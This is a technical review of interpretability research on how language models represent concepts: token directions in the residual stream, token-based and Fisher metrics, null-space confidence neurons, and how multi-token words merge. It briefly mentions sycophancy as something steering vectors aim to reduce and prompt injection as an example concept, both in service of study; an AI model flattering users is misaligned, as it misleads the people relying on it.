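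The reporting task favours token directions to some extent, because j(y) is by construction the direction that raises the score of y, and the task checks whether y gets a high score. The two-hop prompts provide better evidence, because the answer is a different word from the intermediate and other layers have to use the intermediate to reach it.

The shares in the first row are fractions of squared length, which Gurnee and colleagues call variance. A share of 6.5 per cent means that the component is about a quarter as long as the whole concept vector, while the remainder is almost as long as the whole. Rescaling both to the same length in the reporting task therefore enlarged the component almost fourfold relative to the remainder. The comparison shows which direction has the larger effect per unit of length, but not how much each part contributes at its original length.

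A small share can also arise by chance. If token directions were random in a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B, with 128,256 tokens and 4,096 dimensions, the 16 that best matched an arbitrary vector would still account for about 6 per cent of its squared length. This is only a rough comparison, because real token directions are not random and Claude's dimensions are not public. Still, the 6–7 per cent alone doesn't show that concept vectors align with token directions more than chance would predict. The evidence for that is the difference in effect, which chance matches would not produce.

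Holding the token coordinates fixed was meant to test whether the remainder works only by changing them in later layers. The drop from 28 to 6 per cent fits this explanation, but fixing the coordinates also gives the model conflicting information. For example, replacing the remainder for China with that for France leaves "China" active in the fixed coordinates. The result shows that the token coordinates usually prevail in such a conflict. A test with the coordinates set to a neutral value would be needed to find out what the remainder can do without them.

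### Twenty-five directions, less than a tenth of the variance

Gurnee and colleagues also decomposed the model's vectors on ordinary text. They added token directions until the next one would improve the fit less than a random direction. In the first third of the layers, they stopped almost immediately. In the middle layers, they used a median of about 25 directions, which together captured at most 10 percentage points more of the variance than the same number of random directions. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes this as less than a tenth of the model's overall internal activity. "Activity" here has to mean squared length, because the measurement doesn't count concepts or computations.

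Twenty-five active directions may represent fewer than 25 ideas. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory of consciousness that inspired the study, suspected that redundant tokens inflated the count. Experiments with word lists support this suspicion. When the model read a list of 80 unrelated words, the readout at a given comma contained only about six of the words read so far across all the middle layers combined, and only one or two at a single layer. When the list was of animals, nearly all 80 words, including those the model had not yet read, appeared in the readout after the first few items.

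Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as the model focusing on the category and representing it with its members' directions. The same readout could also come from a single "animal" direction that overlaps with j("shark"), j("whale") and so on. A list of active tokens is not enough to tell these cases apart, even when the category has a name.

A vector's length is a poor measure of how much the model uses it. The next layer's MLP, which processes each position separately, responded up to ten times more strongly to token directions than to random directions of the same length. The shares also depend on the ordinary dot product, and weighting directions by their effect on later computation could give quite different figures.

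Removing the J-space content also had an effect out of proportion to its length. At every position, the experimenters removed the ten most active token directions, except those for tokens the model was about to write. When they did this over the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-hop prompts fell to near zero, but the model classified the sentiment of a text and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. On school mathematics problems, its accuracy fell less when it could write out its steps.

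A token's direction can also be active without affecting the task. Gurnee and colleagues tested eight passages that never named their own language, replacing the direction for the passage's language with that for another, such as "Spanish" with "French". This changed which language the model named, and when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when the model had to continue the text, it still wrote fluent Spanish, although the direction for "Spanish" was about as active there as in the other tasks. The model must therefore have also represented the language in some other form, or have drawn directly on the earlier text.

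### Why number words did not swap

The experiment with countries, months, animals and number words tested whether one token direction could serve several tasks. Each category had four tasks, such as naming a country's capital, language or continent, and each task had twelve swaps. At normal strength, the answer that matched the new concept came first in 76 of the 192 swaps. Countries succeeded in 42 of 48 swaps, months and animals together in 34 of 96 (mostly months), and number words in none. Doubling the strength raised the total to 101.

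Swaps worked best where the token direction was already strongly present in the unmodified vector. This follows partly from the swap formula, which produces only a small change when the token is weakly present. The failure with number words therefore shows that little of the model's information about these numbers was in the directions of number tokens, not that the model ignores those directions.

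Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the computation may happen outside the J-space, or that the model's number directions may differ from the tokens' own. These explanations overlap, because a direction far from every short sum of token directions is also outside the J-space. It is still unclear whether the model has a stable direction for each number that works across tasks. One could estimate such directions from activations, as in the two-hop experiment, and swap those instead of the token directions. If the answers changed, the model would have usable directions for numbers, and the only problem would be that they don't match the tokens' directions.

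A separate experiment on Sonnet 4.5 shows that number tokens sometimes work. The model correctly answers "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. Swapping the token direction for the intermediate result "21" with the one for "63" made the model favour 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. Swapping the next intermediate result, "42", for "63" made it favour 70, which is 63 + 7. The same replacement led to different answers at different steps, as expected if later layers calculated with it. But swapping the operands "4" and "17" had essentially no effect. The model used token directions for the results of its arithmetic, but not for the inputs to the first addition.

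The multiplication in the same prompt is nearly an example of a concept without a token. The "2" never appeared in the decomposition as its own direction, but "doubled" did, and swapping it for "tripled" changed the answer to 70. The model seems to have merged the operation and the number into one concept, which has a single-token name. Adding seven has no such name. Swapping the "7" for another number raised the probability of the matching answer, but 49 remained the most likely. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may also have merged the addition into a single operation, for which the lens has no token. If so, the difference between the two steps comes from English and the tokenizer. But the experiment does not rule out that the model handles addition differently.

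### What could be in the remainder

The remainder of a concept vector, about nine-tenths of it, contains everything that distinguishes the concept's prompts from the others and that a few token directions do not capture. Its size does not show that most of the concept is wordless and does little. For France, the remainder could include the country's history, neighbours and cheeses. Nanda gives the example of "Michael Jordan". When a model reads the name, it retrieves basketball, Chicago and other facts at once, before it is clear which of them will be relevant. Much of the remainder may therefore be information about the concept that the task did not require, rather than the concept itself in another form. Some may also be concepts that take several tokens. The size of the remainder also depends on how many token directions the split allows, so no fixed amount of a concept lies outside the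 J-space.

The choice of test concepts also limits the conclusion. Most were sports, countries and similar things with single-token names, which the comparison with a concept's own token direction requires. For these concepts, the experiments support the claim that a small token-related part of the representation is especially important for reporting and multi-step inference, but they don't show what happens when no single token names the concept. A model might represent such a concept with several token directions, with one direction far from any token direction, or in a way that changes with context.

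Sparse autoencoders can find directions without reference to the vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues measured how strongly each feature's scores under the lens concentrate on a few tokens. Excluding features that only promote the next word, at most about 15 per cent passed their threshold at any layer. The features with the least concentrated scores were mostly syntactic, such as one for the first digit of a page range in a citation. But an abstract concept whose effects spread over many words would also get a low value, so a low value is not evidence that a feature is merely syntactic.

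At some layers, the features with the most concentrated scores had a greater effect on the next MLP than the token directions did. Gurnee and colleagues take this as a sign that such features can lie closer to the directions the model uses, since the lens provides only one direction per token. So even when a single token names a concept, that token's direction may only approximate the one the model uses.

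Nanda takes much the same view of the method. He reports replicating the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, so the findings are not specific to Claude, though he doubts that every detail will hold in other models. In the same work, he found preliminary evidence that Chinese characters for "what does this mean" became active on ambiguous sentences and influenced how the model processed them. Token directions may therefore carry abstract content that an English-speaking reader wouldn't think to look for.

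Nanda's explanation for why the lens works is that if many parts of a model produce and use a concept, it is efficient for them to share one direction for it. The concept's effect on output words gives these parts a common reference, so training may gradually pull the shared direction towards the token's. A concept that only one part produces and only one other part uses does not face this pressure and might have its own direction. Nanda therefore thinks a one-to-one match between concepts and tokens is highly unlikely. For example, many models split every number into digits, but he expects a model that computes 22 as an intermediate result to have a direction for twenty-two.

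## Can a token-based metric represent a concept that no token names?

The token-based length of a step Δ is the spread of the logit changes it causes, so Δ has a length whether it stands for gender, prompt injection or no concept. In this sense, a token-based metric can represent every concept that has a direction. But the length can be misleadingly small, the angles can become meaningless, and neither can be used to find the direction.

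### Which directions have length zero?

Under the causal inner product, a step Δ has squared length ΔᵀCov(γ)Δ = ‖CΔ‖²/n, where n is the number of tokens and C is the unembedding matrix with its average row subtracted from every row. This length is zero only if CΔ = 0, which means that Δ changes every logit by the same amount and so leaves all probabilities unchanged. If the rows of C span all d dimensions of the residual stream, only the zero step does this, so every direction has a positive length.

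The rows of C sum to zero, so its rank is at most n − 1, and a model needs at least d + 1 tokens for full rank. GPT-2 Small has enough tokens, with 50,257 for 768 dimensions. *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling* (2025) similarly bounds the rank of a related metric by the dimension of the vectors or that of the space of probability distributions, whichever is smaller. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) requires less than full rank. If a model's vectors occupy only a curved surface within the residual stream, the metric needs to give a positive length only to steps along that surface.

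Full rank also means that the complete list of logit changes determines Δ, because two different steps cannot produce the same CΔ. A direction for prompt injection therefore has an exact description in terms of tokens, but that description contains tens of thousands of numbers. A short list of top tokens omits most of them, as in the image experiments by Fedzechkina and colleagues.

A made-up model with three dimensions and six tokens illustrates the lengths. Let e₁, e₂ and e₃ be orthogonal unit vectors, and let the tokens have the unembedding vectors e₁, −e₁, e₂, −e₂, 0.1e₃ and −0.1e₃. The average vector is zero, and Cov(γ) is diagonal, with entries 1/3, 1/3 and 1/300.

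A unit step along e₁ raises one logit by 1, lowers another by 1 and leaves the other four unchanged. The variance of these changes is 1/3, so the step has length 0.577. A unit step along (e₁ + e₂)/√2 raises the logits of the tokens at e₁ and e₂ by 0.707 each and lowers those of their opposites by the same amount. The variance is again 1/3, so the metric gives both steps the same length, although no token lies along the second direction. Every unit step in the plane of e₁ and e₂ has this length, though only four tokens lie in the plane.

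A unit step along e₃ changes two logits by 0.1 and has a length of only 0.058. Without the last two tokens, its length would be zero, even though four tokens can be enough to span three dimensions. With them, the logits still determine how far a vector extends along e₃, but any error in measuring the logits is multiplied by ten in the estimate. Full rank guarantees that a step in any direction has nonzero length, but it doesn't set a minimum for that length.

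### Strong signals with faint effects on tokens

Trained models have and use directions like e₃. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small that have large output weights but hardly change the logits relative to one another. The paper identifies these neurons by the large ordinary length of their output weights and the low variance of their normalised effects on the logits. This variance is close to the squared token-based length defined above.

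The unembedding matrix explains the mismatch. Its singular values measure how strongly it stretches each of 768 perpendicular directions, and they fall almost to zero at about the 755th. The last dozen or so directions form what Stolfo and colleagues call an effective null space, and the neurons write almost entirely into it.

Neurons that write to the null space of the unembedding influence the output through the rescaling before the unembedding. This step divides the vector by its overall size, so anything that makes the vector longer shrinks the rest of its content. If the part of a vector that affects the logits has length L, and a neuron adds a component of length L in the null space, the total length becomes √2 L. After the rescaling, every logit is 0.71 times what it was. A lead of 4 between the top two logits falls to 2.8, which reduces the odds between them from about 55 to 17. The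 top token stays the same, but its probability falls. The token-based length of the neuron's contribution is still close to zero, because the formula treats logits as a linear function of the original vector, when they are linear only in the rescaled one.

To test this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues replaced the activation of each of six such neurons with its average, once letting the size used for rescaling change as usual and once holding it fixed. Holding it fixed removed much, and in some cases most, of the neurons' effect on the model's loss, but made no significant difference for 100 random neurons. They found similar neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. When a text repeats itself, the neurons lower the model's confidence that the repetition will continue, which limits the increase in loss if it stops.

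The final layer is a special case, since no later layer can use its output. Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, looked at earlier layers of the LLaMA2 models and called the 5 per cent of directions with the smallest singular values "dark". In the 13B model these are 256 of 5,120 directions. Deleting them after the early layers raised the model's loss sharply and made it generate repeated fragments, so they carry more than noise. By contrast, removing a quarter of all directions after layer 12 while keeping the dark ones raised the average loss only from 2.47 to 2.74.

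The cause was the first token of each text. Attention heads, the components that copy information between positions, must distribute a fixed amount of attention, and many of them place the excess on the first token. An early layer writes a very large, almost completely dark vector at this position, which later heads use to direct their excess attention there. The last few layers erase the vector. The model depends on it even though it has almost no direct effect on the logits.

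Cancedda had expected that models might keep long-range information about a text in directions where it would not disturb the next prediction, which is closer to the concern about unnamed concepts. The results are evidence against this, at least for LLaMA2. When Cancedda swapped the filtered parts between different texts, leaving only the first token unchanged, the last 5 per cent of directions no longer made a special difference to the loss. If those directions had held information about each text that the model relied on heavily, the swap should have raised the loss more. However, average loss would hardly change for a concept that matters in only one text in a thousand.

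Later work has found more functions for these directions, but no clear case of one that represents an abstract concept. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) reports that some sparse autoencoder features that are active on a large share of tokens lie in the near-null space of the unembedding. Removing some of these features changed the model's uncertainty far more than removing random features did. Removing others had a negligible effect on it, so their function is unclear. In *Context Copying Modulation* (2025), removing the confidence neurons switched models between answering from the prompt and answering from their training more often than removing random sets of neurons did. This is closer to a property one might search for, since whether a model relies on its context affects how it handles false or hostile text. But changing a model's confidence can tip a close decision between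 two answers even if the neurons don't encode where each answer came from.

### Weighting tokens by the current prediction

The causal inner product gives every token the same weight. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) instead weight each token by its current probability. They point out that the earlier framework kept certain differences between logits fixed, but the probabilities can still change because they also depend on all the other logits.

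The new weights come from a standard measure of how far one probability distribution p is from another, p′: the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under p of log(p/p′). Let A(λ) be the logarithm of the sum of exp(λ · γ(y)) over the vocabulary. Moving the final vector from λ to λ + Δ then gives a divergence of

KL = A(λ + Δ) − A(λ) − Δ · E_p[γ].

The slope of A at λ is E_p[γ], so the first-order terms cancel, and for small steps what remains is

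KL ≈ ½ ΔᵀHΔ, with H = Cov_p(γ).

H is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors of tokens drawn from the model's predicted distribution. Statisticians call H the Fisher information matrix, and the metric it defines is the Fisher metric. If the model predicts every token with equal probability, H equals Cov(γ).

In the six-token model, suppose the tokens at e₁ and −e₁ each have probability 0.49 and the other four each have probability 0.005. The lengths of unit steps change as follows.

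| Unit step along | All tokens weighted equally | Weighted by this prediction |
|---|---|---|
| e₁ | 0.577 | 0.990 |
| (e₁ + e₂)/√2 | 0.577 | 0.704 |
| e₂ | 0.577 | 0.100 |
| e₃ | 0.058 | 0.010 |

The Fisher metric better predicts how a step will change the model's next word, but it gives the same direction a different length in each context. If the model is choosing between "father" and "uncle" after "He is my", a small step towards "mother" has almost no effect on the prediction, because it multiplies a probability that is close to zero. Park and colleagues use this example to explain why their own steering method can fail. The method requires a step Δ for which HΔ equals a small multiple of the probe direction, and no such step exists when only male words are likely. They therefore add a small multiple of the identity matrix to H. Steering then begins by making the prediction less certain,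 until female words are likely enough for the gender direction to have an effect.

A concept without a token would also have a short Fisher length whenever the current prediction does not depend on it. In the image experiments, for example, the colour of an object that nobody asked about should have a short length just before the answer "yes" or "no", even though probes could read it. After the question "What colour is the cube?", the length would be much longer. A short Fisher length in one context is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks a concept or won't use it later.

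### Carrying the metric back to the middle layers

At a middle layer, a step Δ reaches the final vector as approximately J_xΔ, where J_x is the Jacobian for the text x. Substituting this into the previous formula gives

KL ≈ ½ ΔᵀF_xΔ, with F_x = J_xᵀH_xJ_x.

Mathematicians call F_x a pullback metric because it measures a step at the middle layer using lengths defined at a later layer. Unlike the ordinary dot product, it does not depend on the coordinates chosen for the middle layer, because J_xΔ is the same in all of them.

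The approximation is accurate for small steps. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) compared predicted and measured divergences in 99 cases, drawn from three depths in each of 11 models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. The ratios had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224. Picozzi also switched off sparse autoencoder features in Pythia-410M, one at a time. Over 303 such interventions, the pullback length had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the features' effects on the output, compared with 0.896 for how active the features were. The autoencoder learns its features without reference to the vocabulary, so this is direct evidence that a token-based metric can measure directions whether or not a token names them. However, the metric measures only their effect on the next prediction, and the experiment covered 57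 features in a small model.

Another option, which takes less compute, is to use one fixed metric at every layer. *Curved Inference* (2025) computes all distances and angles in the residual stream with UᵀU, where U is the unembedding matrix. Like the logit lens, this assumes that coordinates keep the same meaning at every layer. Because the formula does not subtract the average row of U, it also assigns a nonzero length to some steps that don't change any token's probability.

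In *FishBack*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) computed the pullback metric exactly for GPT-2 Small in 100 contexts per layer. At layer 3, the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue was typically about 95 million, so a unit step in the most sensitive direction is almost 10,000 times as long under this metric as one in the least sensitive. The effective number of directions, a measure of how evenly the eigenvalues share their total, was 18 out of 768 at layer 3 and 131 at layer 11. In two models with 8 billion parameters, it was between 3 and 6 at every layer they tested, though they could compute only the 50 largest eigenvalues there.

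Despite these small numbers, the other directions are not lost on the way to the output. Wang and colleagues prove that a direction has length zero at one layer if and only if the next layer maps it to a direction of length zero. So if every layer's Jacobian is invertible, the number of zero-length directions is the same at every layer. The early layers accumulate directions with very short but nonzero lengths. The 18 directions also belong to a single context. If we average pullback metrics over contexts, a direction has length zero only if it has length zero in all of them, so concepts that matter in different contexts can all keep a positive length.

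Short directions are a particular problem for steering. To raise a concept's score by a set amount with the least change to the prediction, Wang and colleagues multiply the direction for reading the concept by the inverse of F_x, which favours directions with little measured effect. In the six-token model with equal weights, suppose that a score increases equally along e₁ and e₃. The step that changes the prediction least is then 100 times as long along e₃ as along e₁. If a later layer used e₃ for something that the metric did not count, the step would disturb it most. Wang and colleagues limit this effect by adding a term that keeps F_x from being nearly singular.

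The metric gave modest gains in tests on three kinds of verb ending. Using it instead of the ordinary dot product in the same procedure reduced unwanted changes to the prediction by a median factor of 1.3 on GPT-2 Small, and by 1.8 and 2.5 in the early and middle layers of the two larger models. It had no significant advantage in the deepest layers tested in those models.

These pullback lengths measure only how a step changes the prediction of the token right after the position where the step occurs. This can be too narrow. In an attention sink, for example, the vector at the first token matters mainly for predictions at later positions. One could add the pullback metrics for those positions too, much as the Jacobian lens includes later positions in its average. A direction would then have length zero only if small steps along it changed none of the counted predictions, which is a far stronger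 condition than leaving the next-token prediction unchanged.

### Effects that cancel in an average

The Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* averages J_x over contexts, so effects in opposite directions can cancel. Averaging the squared lengths of the effects avoids this.

Suppose a direction v encodes that a number is even. A step along v makes "yes" more likely after "Is it even?" and "no" more likely after "Is it odd?". In the six-token model, let "yes" and "no" have the vectors e₁ and −e₁, and let J_xv be e₁ in half of the contexts and −e₁ in the other half. The average Jacobian J then gives Jv = 0, so the lens gives v a score of zero for every token. But the squared length of J_xv is 1/3 in every context, so averaging the squared lengths gives v a length of √(1/3) ≈ 0.577.

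A few lines of algebra show that this holds in general. Write Σ for Cov(γ), and ‖a‖² for aᵀΣa. For any direction v,

vᵀ(E[J_xᵀΣJ_x] − JᵀΣJ)v = E‖J_xv‖² − ‖Jv‖² = E‖J_xv − Jv‖² ≥ 0.

The middle step is the usual rule that an average square minus the square of the average is a variance. The matrix in brackets is therefore positive semidefinite, meaning that no direction gets a negative value from it. Averaging squared lengths never gives less than taking the length after averaging, and the difference is exactly how much the effect of v varies between contexts. (With Fisher weights, Σ would change from one context to the next and this equation would no longer apply, but squared lengths still cannot cancel, because none of them is negative.)

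Real effects will rarely cancel completely. If v raises "yes" in three quarters of the contexts and "no" in the rest, Jv is half of e₁, and the squared length after averaging is a quarter of the average squared length. With a 60–40 split, the fraction falls to 4 per cent. The direction for even numbers would probably also make the word "even" more likely in most contexts, so the lens would list "even". A concept is absent from the lens only if it has no consistent effect on any word. This seems least likely for concepts people often mention by name, and more likely for those that mainly alter how a model treats other information.

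Picozzi used an averaged pullback metric for a different purpose, to limit the side effects of steering. For each of two objectives, preferring true completions and avoiding sycophancy, Picozzi computed one steering vector from four prompts, using the average metric of four other prompts. In all 24 combinations of model, objective and strength, the vector shifted the model's preferences in the intended direction on average across eight new prompts. On text that it was meant to leave unchanged, the vector altered predictions about three to six times less than one computed with the ordinary dot product. That text consisted of continuations of the same four prompts that supplied the metric, so the result does not show how far the protection extends to other text.

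The averaged squared length is the same for v and −v, and it does not record which tokens rose. In the example, it shows that v matters somewhere, but does not link v to "yes", "no" or even numbers. The averaged metric keeps directions that the lens can lose, but unlike the lens, it gives no words. One could combine the two by looking for directions where their lengths differ most, since the lens averages away the effects of these directions. None of the works on pullback metrics described above tries this, and such directions would still need interpretation.

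### Right angles without output contrasts

Under its assumptions, the causal inner product also guarantees that the directions of concepts that can vary independently are at right angles, but only if tokens exist for every combination of the concepts' values. No single token expresses whether a text contains a prompt injection, so the guarantee does not cover that concept's direction.

One can still compute the angle between such a direction and any other. Suppose that the six-token model encoded "this text gives an instruction" along e₁ and "this text comes from a stranger" along (e₁ + e₂)/√2. A text can have either property, both or neither, so the concepts can vary independently, but the angle between their directions is 45 degrees. The guarantee does not apply to these concepts, so this angle would not contradict it, and a right angle would not show that the concepts are independent.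 For concepts without output contrasts, an angle describes how similar their effects on the logits are, and any claim about meaning needs separate evidence.

Part of the framework remains valid when only one of the concepts has an output contrast. Let w be any change to the final vector. Adding w changes the log-odds of "queen" against "king" by exactly w · (γ("queen") − γ("king")), even if no token expresses what w represents. So given a candidate direction for prompt injection, we can check whether adding it would also change gender, language or verb tense in the output. The same check works approximately at a middle layer, with J_xw in place of w.

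### A metric has no favourite direction

Even if the metric gives every direction a positive length, it cannot by itself reveal which directions represent concepts. After whitening, the metric is the ordinary dot product, so the vectors of length one form a sphere, on which no direction is geometrically special. Rotating the sphere preserves all lengths and angles but can move every concept direction.

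One can compute the eigenvectors of Cov(γ) from the vocabulary alone, but they are the directions in which token-based length is largest or smallest relative to ordinary length, and ordinary length depends on the model's arbitrary coordinates. They also need not be concepts that anyone is looking for. According to Cancedda, the strongest such direction in the LLaMA2 models (computed without subtracting the average token) mostly reflects token frequency. Comparing two lengths can still lead to a discovery when the second length carries information of its own. The confidence neurons stood out because training had given them large weights, and the unembedding matrix did not contain that information.

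So each of the methods above gets its direction from somewhere else. Wang and colleagues take theirs from pairs such as "run" and "runs", so their concepts all have output contrasts even though their metric does not need any. Picozzi starts from a quantity to increase, such as the log-odds of one answer over another, and uses its gradient. Park and colleagues assume that a good linear probe is already available, and say it is unclear in general how to identify one. Their proof also requires the probe to stay accurate as the vector moves away from the probe's training data, which nobody can guarantee.

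The method of Nguyen and Leng separates the two jobs most clearly, because the prompts supply the direction and the metric sets how much each pair counts. The method takes the differences between the model's vectors on paired prompts, such as truthful and untruthful ones. In one version, each difference is divided by its token-based length and the results are added up. The metric would not affect the resulting direction if all the differences were parallel, but it can change it a great deal if they are not. In the six-token model, take one difference of e₁ and another of e₃. With ordinary lengths, their sum lies halfway between them. With token-based lengths, e₃ counts ten times as much and the sum lies within 6 degrees of it, because dividing by a small length magnifies differences that hardly show up in the vocabulary. Whether this helps depends on whether the magnified part is the concept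 itself or an accidental difference between the prompts.

Naming a concept requires information beyond the length and the token scores. In the six-token model, infinitely many directions have a length of 0.577, so the length cannot identify any of them. The token scores distinguish these directions, but for (e₁ + e₂)/√2 two tokens tie for the highest score, and a reader would still have to connect the two words, as with "prompt" and "injection".

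## How does a model represent words and names that take several tokens?

When a tokenizer splits a word or name into several tokens, the language model has to connect the pieces. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "northeastern", which Llama-2-7B's tokenizer splits into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". None of these pieces means north or east, and the whole word has neither an input vector nor an unembedding vector. But the model can combine the pieces into one internal vector for the word, usually in its early layers and at the position of the last piece. Researchers call this detokenization.

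### From pieces to a word

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) took words that Llama-2-7B normally reads as single tokens and split them into pieces, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts". They then compared the residual-stream vector at the last piece with the model's input vectors, the vectors that tokens have before the first layer. At layer 15, the closest input vector belonged to the original word in more than 80 per cent of cases. For 93.2 per cent of the words, this happened in at least one layer.

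Words that take several tokens have no single input vector to compare with, so Kaplan and colleagues inserted the vector from the last piece into a new prompt, in which they asked the model to repeat a word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out all the pieces in 64 per cent of cases. Guessing the word from its ending cannot explain most of this result, because the vector contained the last piece from the start, yet the rate rose rapidly around layers 3 and 4. For 22.6 per cent of the words, no layer's vector worked. The model may never have formed a single vector for these words, or the prompt may have failed to recover it.

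Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the model has an inner lexicon larger than its tokenizer's vocabulary. In their account, attention first gathers information from a word's tokens at the last one, and the MLPs then retrieve the whole word from memory. Attention from the last token to the one before it was high in the first two or three layers, then fell by up to 90 per cent. To test the MLPs' role, the researchers split words like "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and removed the MLP outputs that matched the whole word, in about 5 per cent of layers. Recovery of the word fell from 85 to 18 per cent, while removing the same number of random outputs had little or no effect.

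Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, separated the two steps more cleanly by pairing split words that share a piece. Llama-2-7B merges "po" and "or" into a vector very similar to the one for "poor", but "err" and "or" give a vector quite unlike the one for "error". They copied the output of attention at "or" from the first word to the second, in the model's second layer only. Over 6,409 such pairs, this moved the second vector's similarity to the first word 53 per cent of the way from its original value to that of a successful merge. In pairs that share their first piece, such as "folder" and "food", copying the attention output moved the similarity only 1 per cent of the way, while copying the MLP output moved it 53 per cent. Attention therefore supplies information about the earlier piece, and the MLP combines it with the last one. They found the same pattern in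 twelve models from eight families.

They disagree with Kaplan and colleagues about retrieval from memory. As they scaled the MLP's output from zero to its normal strength, the similarity to the unsplit word rose smoothly, and they take this to rule out the lookup of a stored entry. This argument is not convincing, because scaling a vector retrieved by lookup would also change the similarity smoothly. Varying the MLP's input would be a better test.

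Merging can fail even for common words. After "ad" and "vanced", the model predicted much the same continuations as after "advanced". After "advance" and "d", it predicted "raft" and "iet", as though the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet". Busigin and Pinter ranked their split words by how closely the final vectors matched those of the unsplit words. The model's most likely next token was the same as for the unsplit word 78 per cent of the time in the top fifth and 24 per cent in the bottom fifth.

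The result for split words also holds in larger models. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, tested five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters on 500 single-token words, each split in two, as "airport" is into "air" and "port". They gave each model the pieces in a fixed prompt, derived a vector from the positions that followed, and compared it with the Jacobian lens's token directions for all 500 words. The vector was closest to the original word's direction in 98.0 to 99.8 per cent of cases. Averaging the directions of the two pieces instead identified the word in at most 66.8 per cent of cases. So a vector can closely match a token's direction even if that token appears nowhere in the text.

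### "Layla" in three pieces

*Defragmenting Language Models* (Mehta, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) uses the name "Layla" as an example. The tokenizer splits it into "L", "ay" and "la", and at first the vector at each position encodes only its own piece. After the first layer, inserting the vector at "ay" into a repetition prompt already makes the model write "Lay", so that vector must have received information about the "L". The vector at "la" can draw on both earlier positions, and by the fifth layer inserting it makes the model write the whole name. From then on, later positions can get "Layla" by attending to "la" alone.

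Words split into more pieces take a few more layers to merge. Busigin and Pinter split single-token English words into two to six pieces and checked when the vector at the last piece contained enough to close 80 per cent of the gap. In a 32-layer model, counting from zero, this happened by layer 2 for two pieces and layer 6 for six. The middle pieces help to pass on information about the first. When they replaced the vectors at all the middle positions with those from a word that had failed to merge, the similarity at the last piece fell by up to 9 per cent for three-piece words and up to 21 per cent for five-piece words.

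English words are an easy case because tokenizers usually split them into fewer tokens than words in many other languages. Mehta and colleagues found that the tokenizer of Qwen3, a family of models from Alibaba, produces over four times as many tokens in Hindi as in English for the same content, and about ten times as many in Odia. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports a similar figure, three to five times, for Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. In a script that the tokenizer covers poorly, a token may be only one byte of a character.

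Mehta and colleagues worked with fourteen languages, mainly on a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, and saw words merge progressively in languages from English to Gujarati. When they searched for merged parts of words as well as whole words, they found two to three times as many units to add to the vocabulary. The vectors were less useful in languages that Qwen3 does not officially support, such as Amharic, probably because the model represents those languages less well. Merging also seemed to work better in larger models, though one of the four sizes they compared did not fit the trend. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025), fine-tuning improved the assembly of words in Arabic and German but increased fragmentation in Chinese. Success rates from English therefore do not reliably predict how often a word in another language ends up as one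 vector.

### What happens to the separate tokens

In a 2024 study, Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B to identify the current token and its neighbours from the vector at each position. At the last token of a name such as "Star Wars", the probes' accuracy dropped sharply in the early layers, both for "Wars" and for "Star" before it. Accuracy did not drop this way at the earlier tokens of a name. The effect appeared in 5,063 factual prompts about named subjects and for 80,606 multi-token words from Wikipedia. Feucht and colleagues call it token erasure and interpret it as a trace of the process that forms whole words and names.

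Despite the term "erasure", the information often seems to remain. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiments on the same model, vectors from layers 5 to 7 were often enough for it to write out every piece of a word, so the later layers could evidently recover a spelling that the probes could no longer read. The probes were linear and learned from all kinds of tokens, so they would miss a spelling encoded in some other way. The vector seems to stop representing the pieces as separate tokens and instead represent a single item from which the model can produce them.

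Feucht and colleagues also tried to use erasure to list the models' inner lexicons. From 500 Wikipedia articles, they recovered about 1,800 sequences for Llama-2-7B, of which 44.9 per cent were multi-token words or names. But the list contained less than 2 per cent of the multi-token words in the articles. For Llama-3-8B, whose vocabulary is four times as large, only 5 per cent of the sequences were multi-token words or names. Erasure is clear in averages over thousands of examples, but its absence in a single case is weak evidence about whether the model has merged a word.

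### Are names stored in one place?

Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, studied names from news texts in Pythia and Phi models with up to 7 billion parameters. The median name had three tokens. For each layer, they trained a vector that works as an instruction to write out a name. They then gave the model only this instruction and the vector from the name's last token. The best models reproduced up to 65 per cent of the names exactly. As a control, they tested random three-token sequences from the same texts, and Phi-2 reproduced at most 9 per cent of them.

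Part of the 65 per cent does not depend on merging. In Phi-2, the input vector of the last token, which contains nothing about the tokens before it, was enough to recover 33 per cent of the names, some of which were single tokens. Vectors from the middle layers raised this to 64 per cent. However, the test requires an exact match, so if the text has "NYC" and the model writes "New York City", this counts as an error even though the model has identified the right place.

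A name's frequency in training data affected the results more than its length did. For frequent names, the vector at the last token usually contained the whole name, but for rare names it often did not. When Morand and colleagues also gave Phi-2 the original text, it reproduced 93 per cent of names, compared with at most 19 per cent of random sequences. The model could therefore identify where a name began and ended even when the last vector did not contain the full name. Such a name can function as a unit while its spelling is spread across several vectors, which attention can read.

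Reproducing a name is also different from representing what it refers to. Averaging the vectors at all of a name's tokens made its spelling easier to recover, but made it harder to map a landmark to its country with a linear transformation. The vector at the last token seems to hold facts about the landmark that averaging dilutes.

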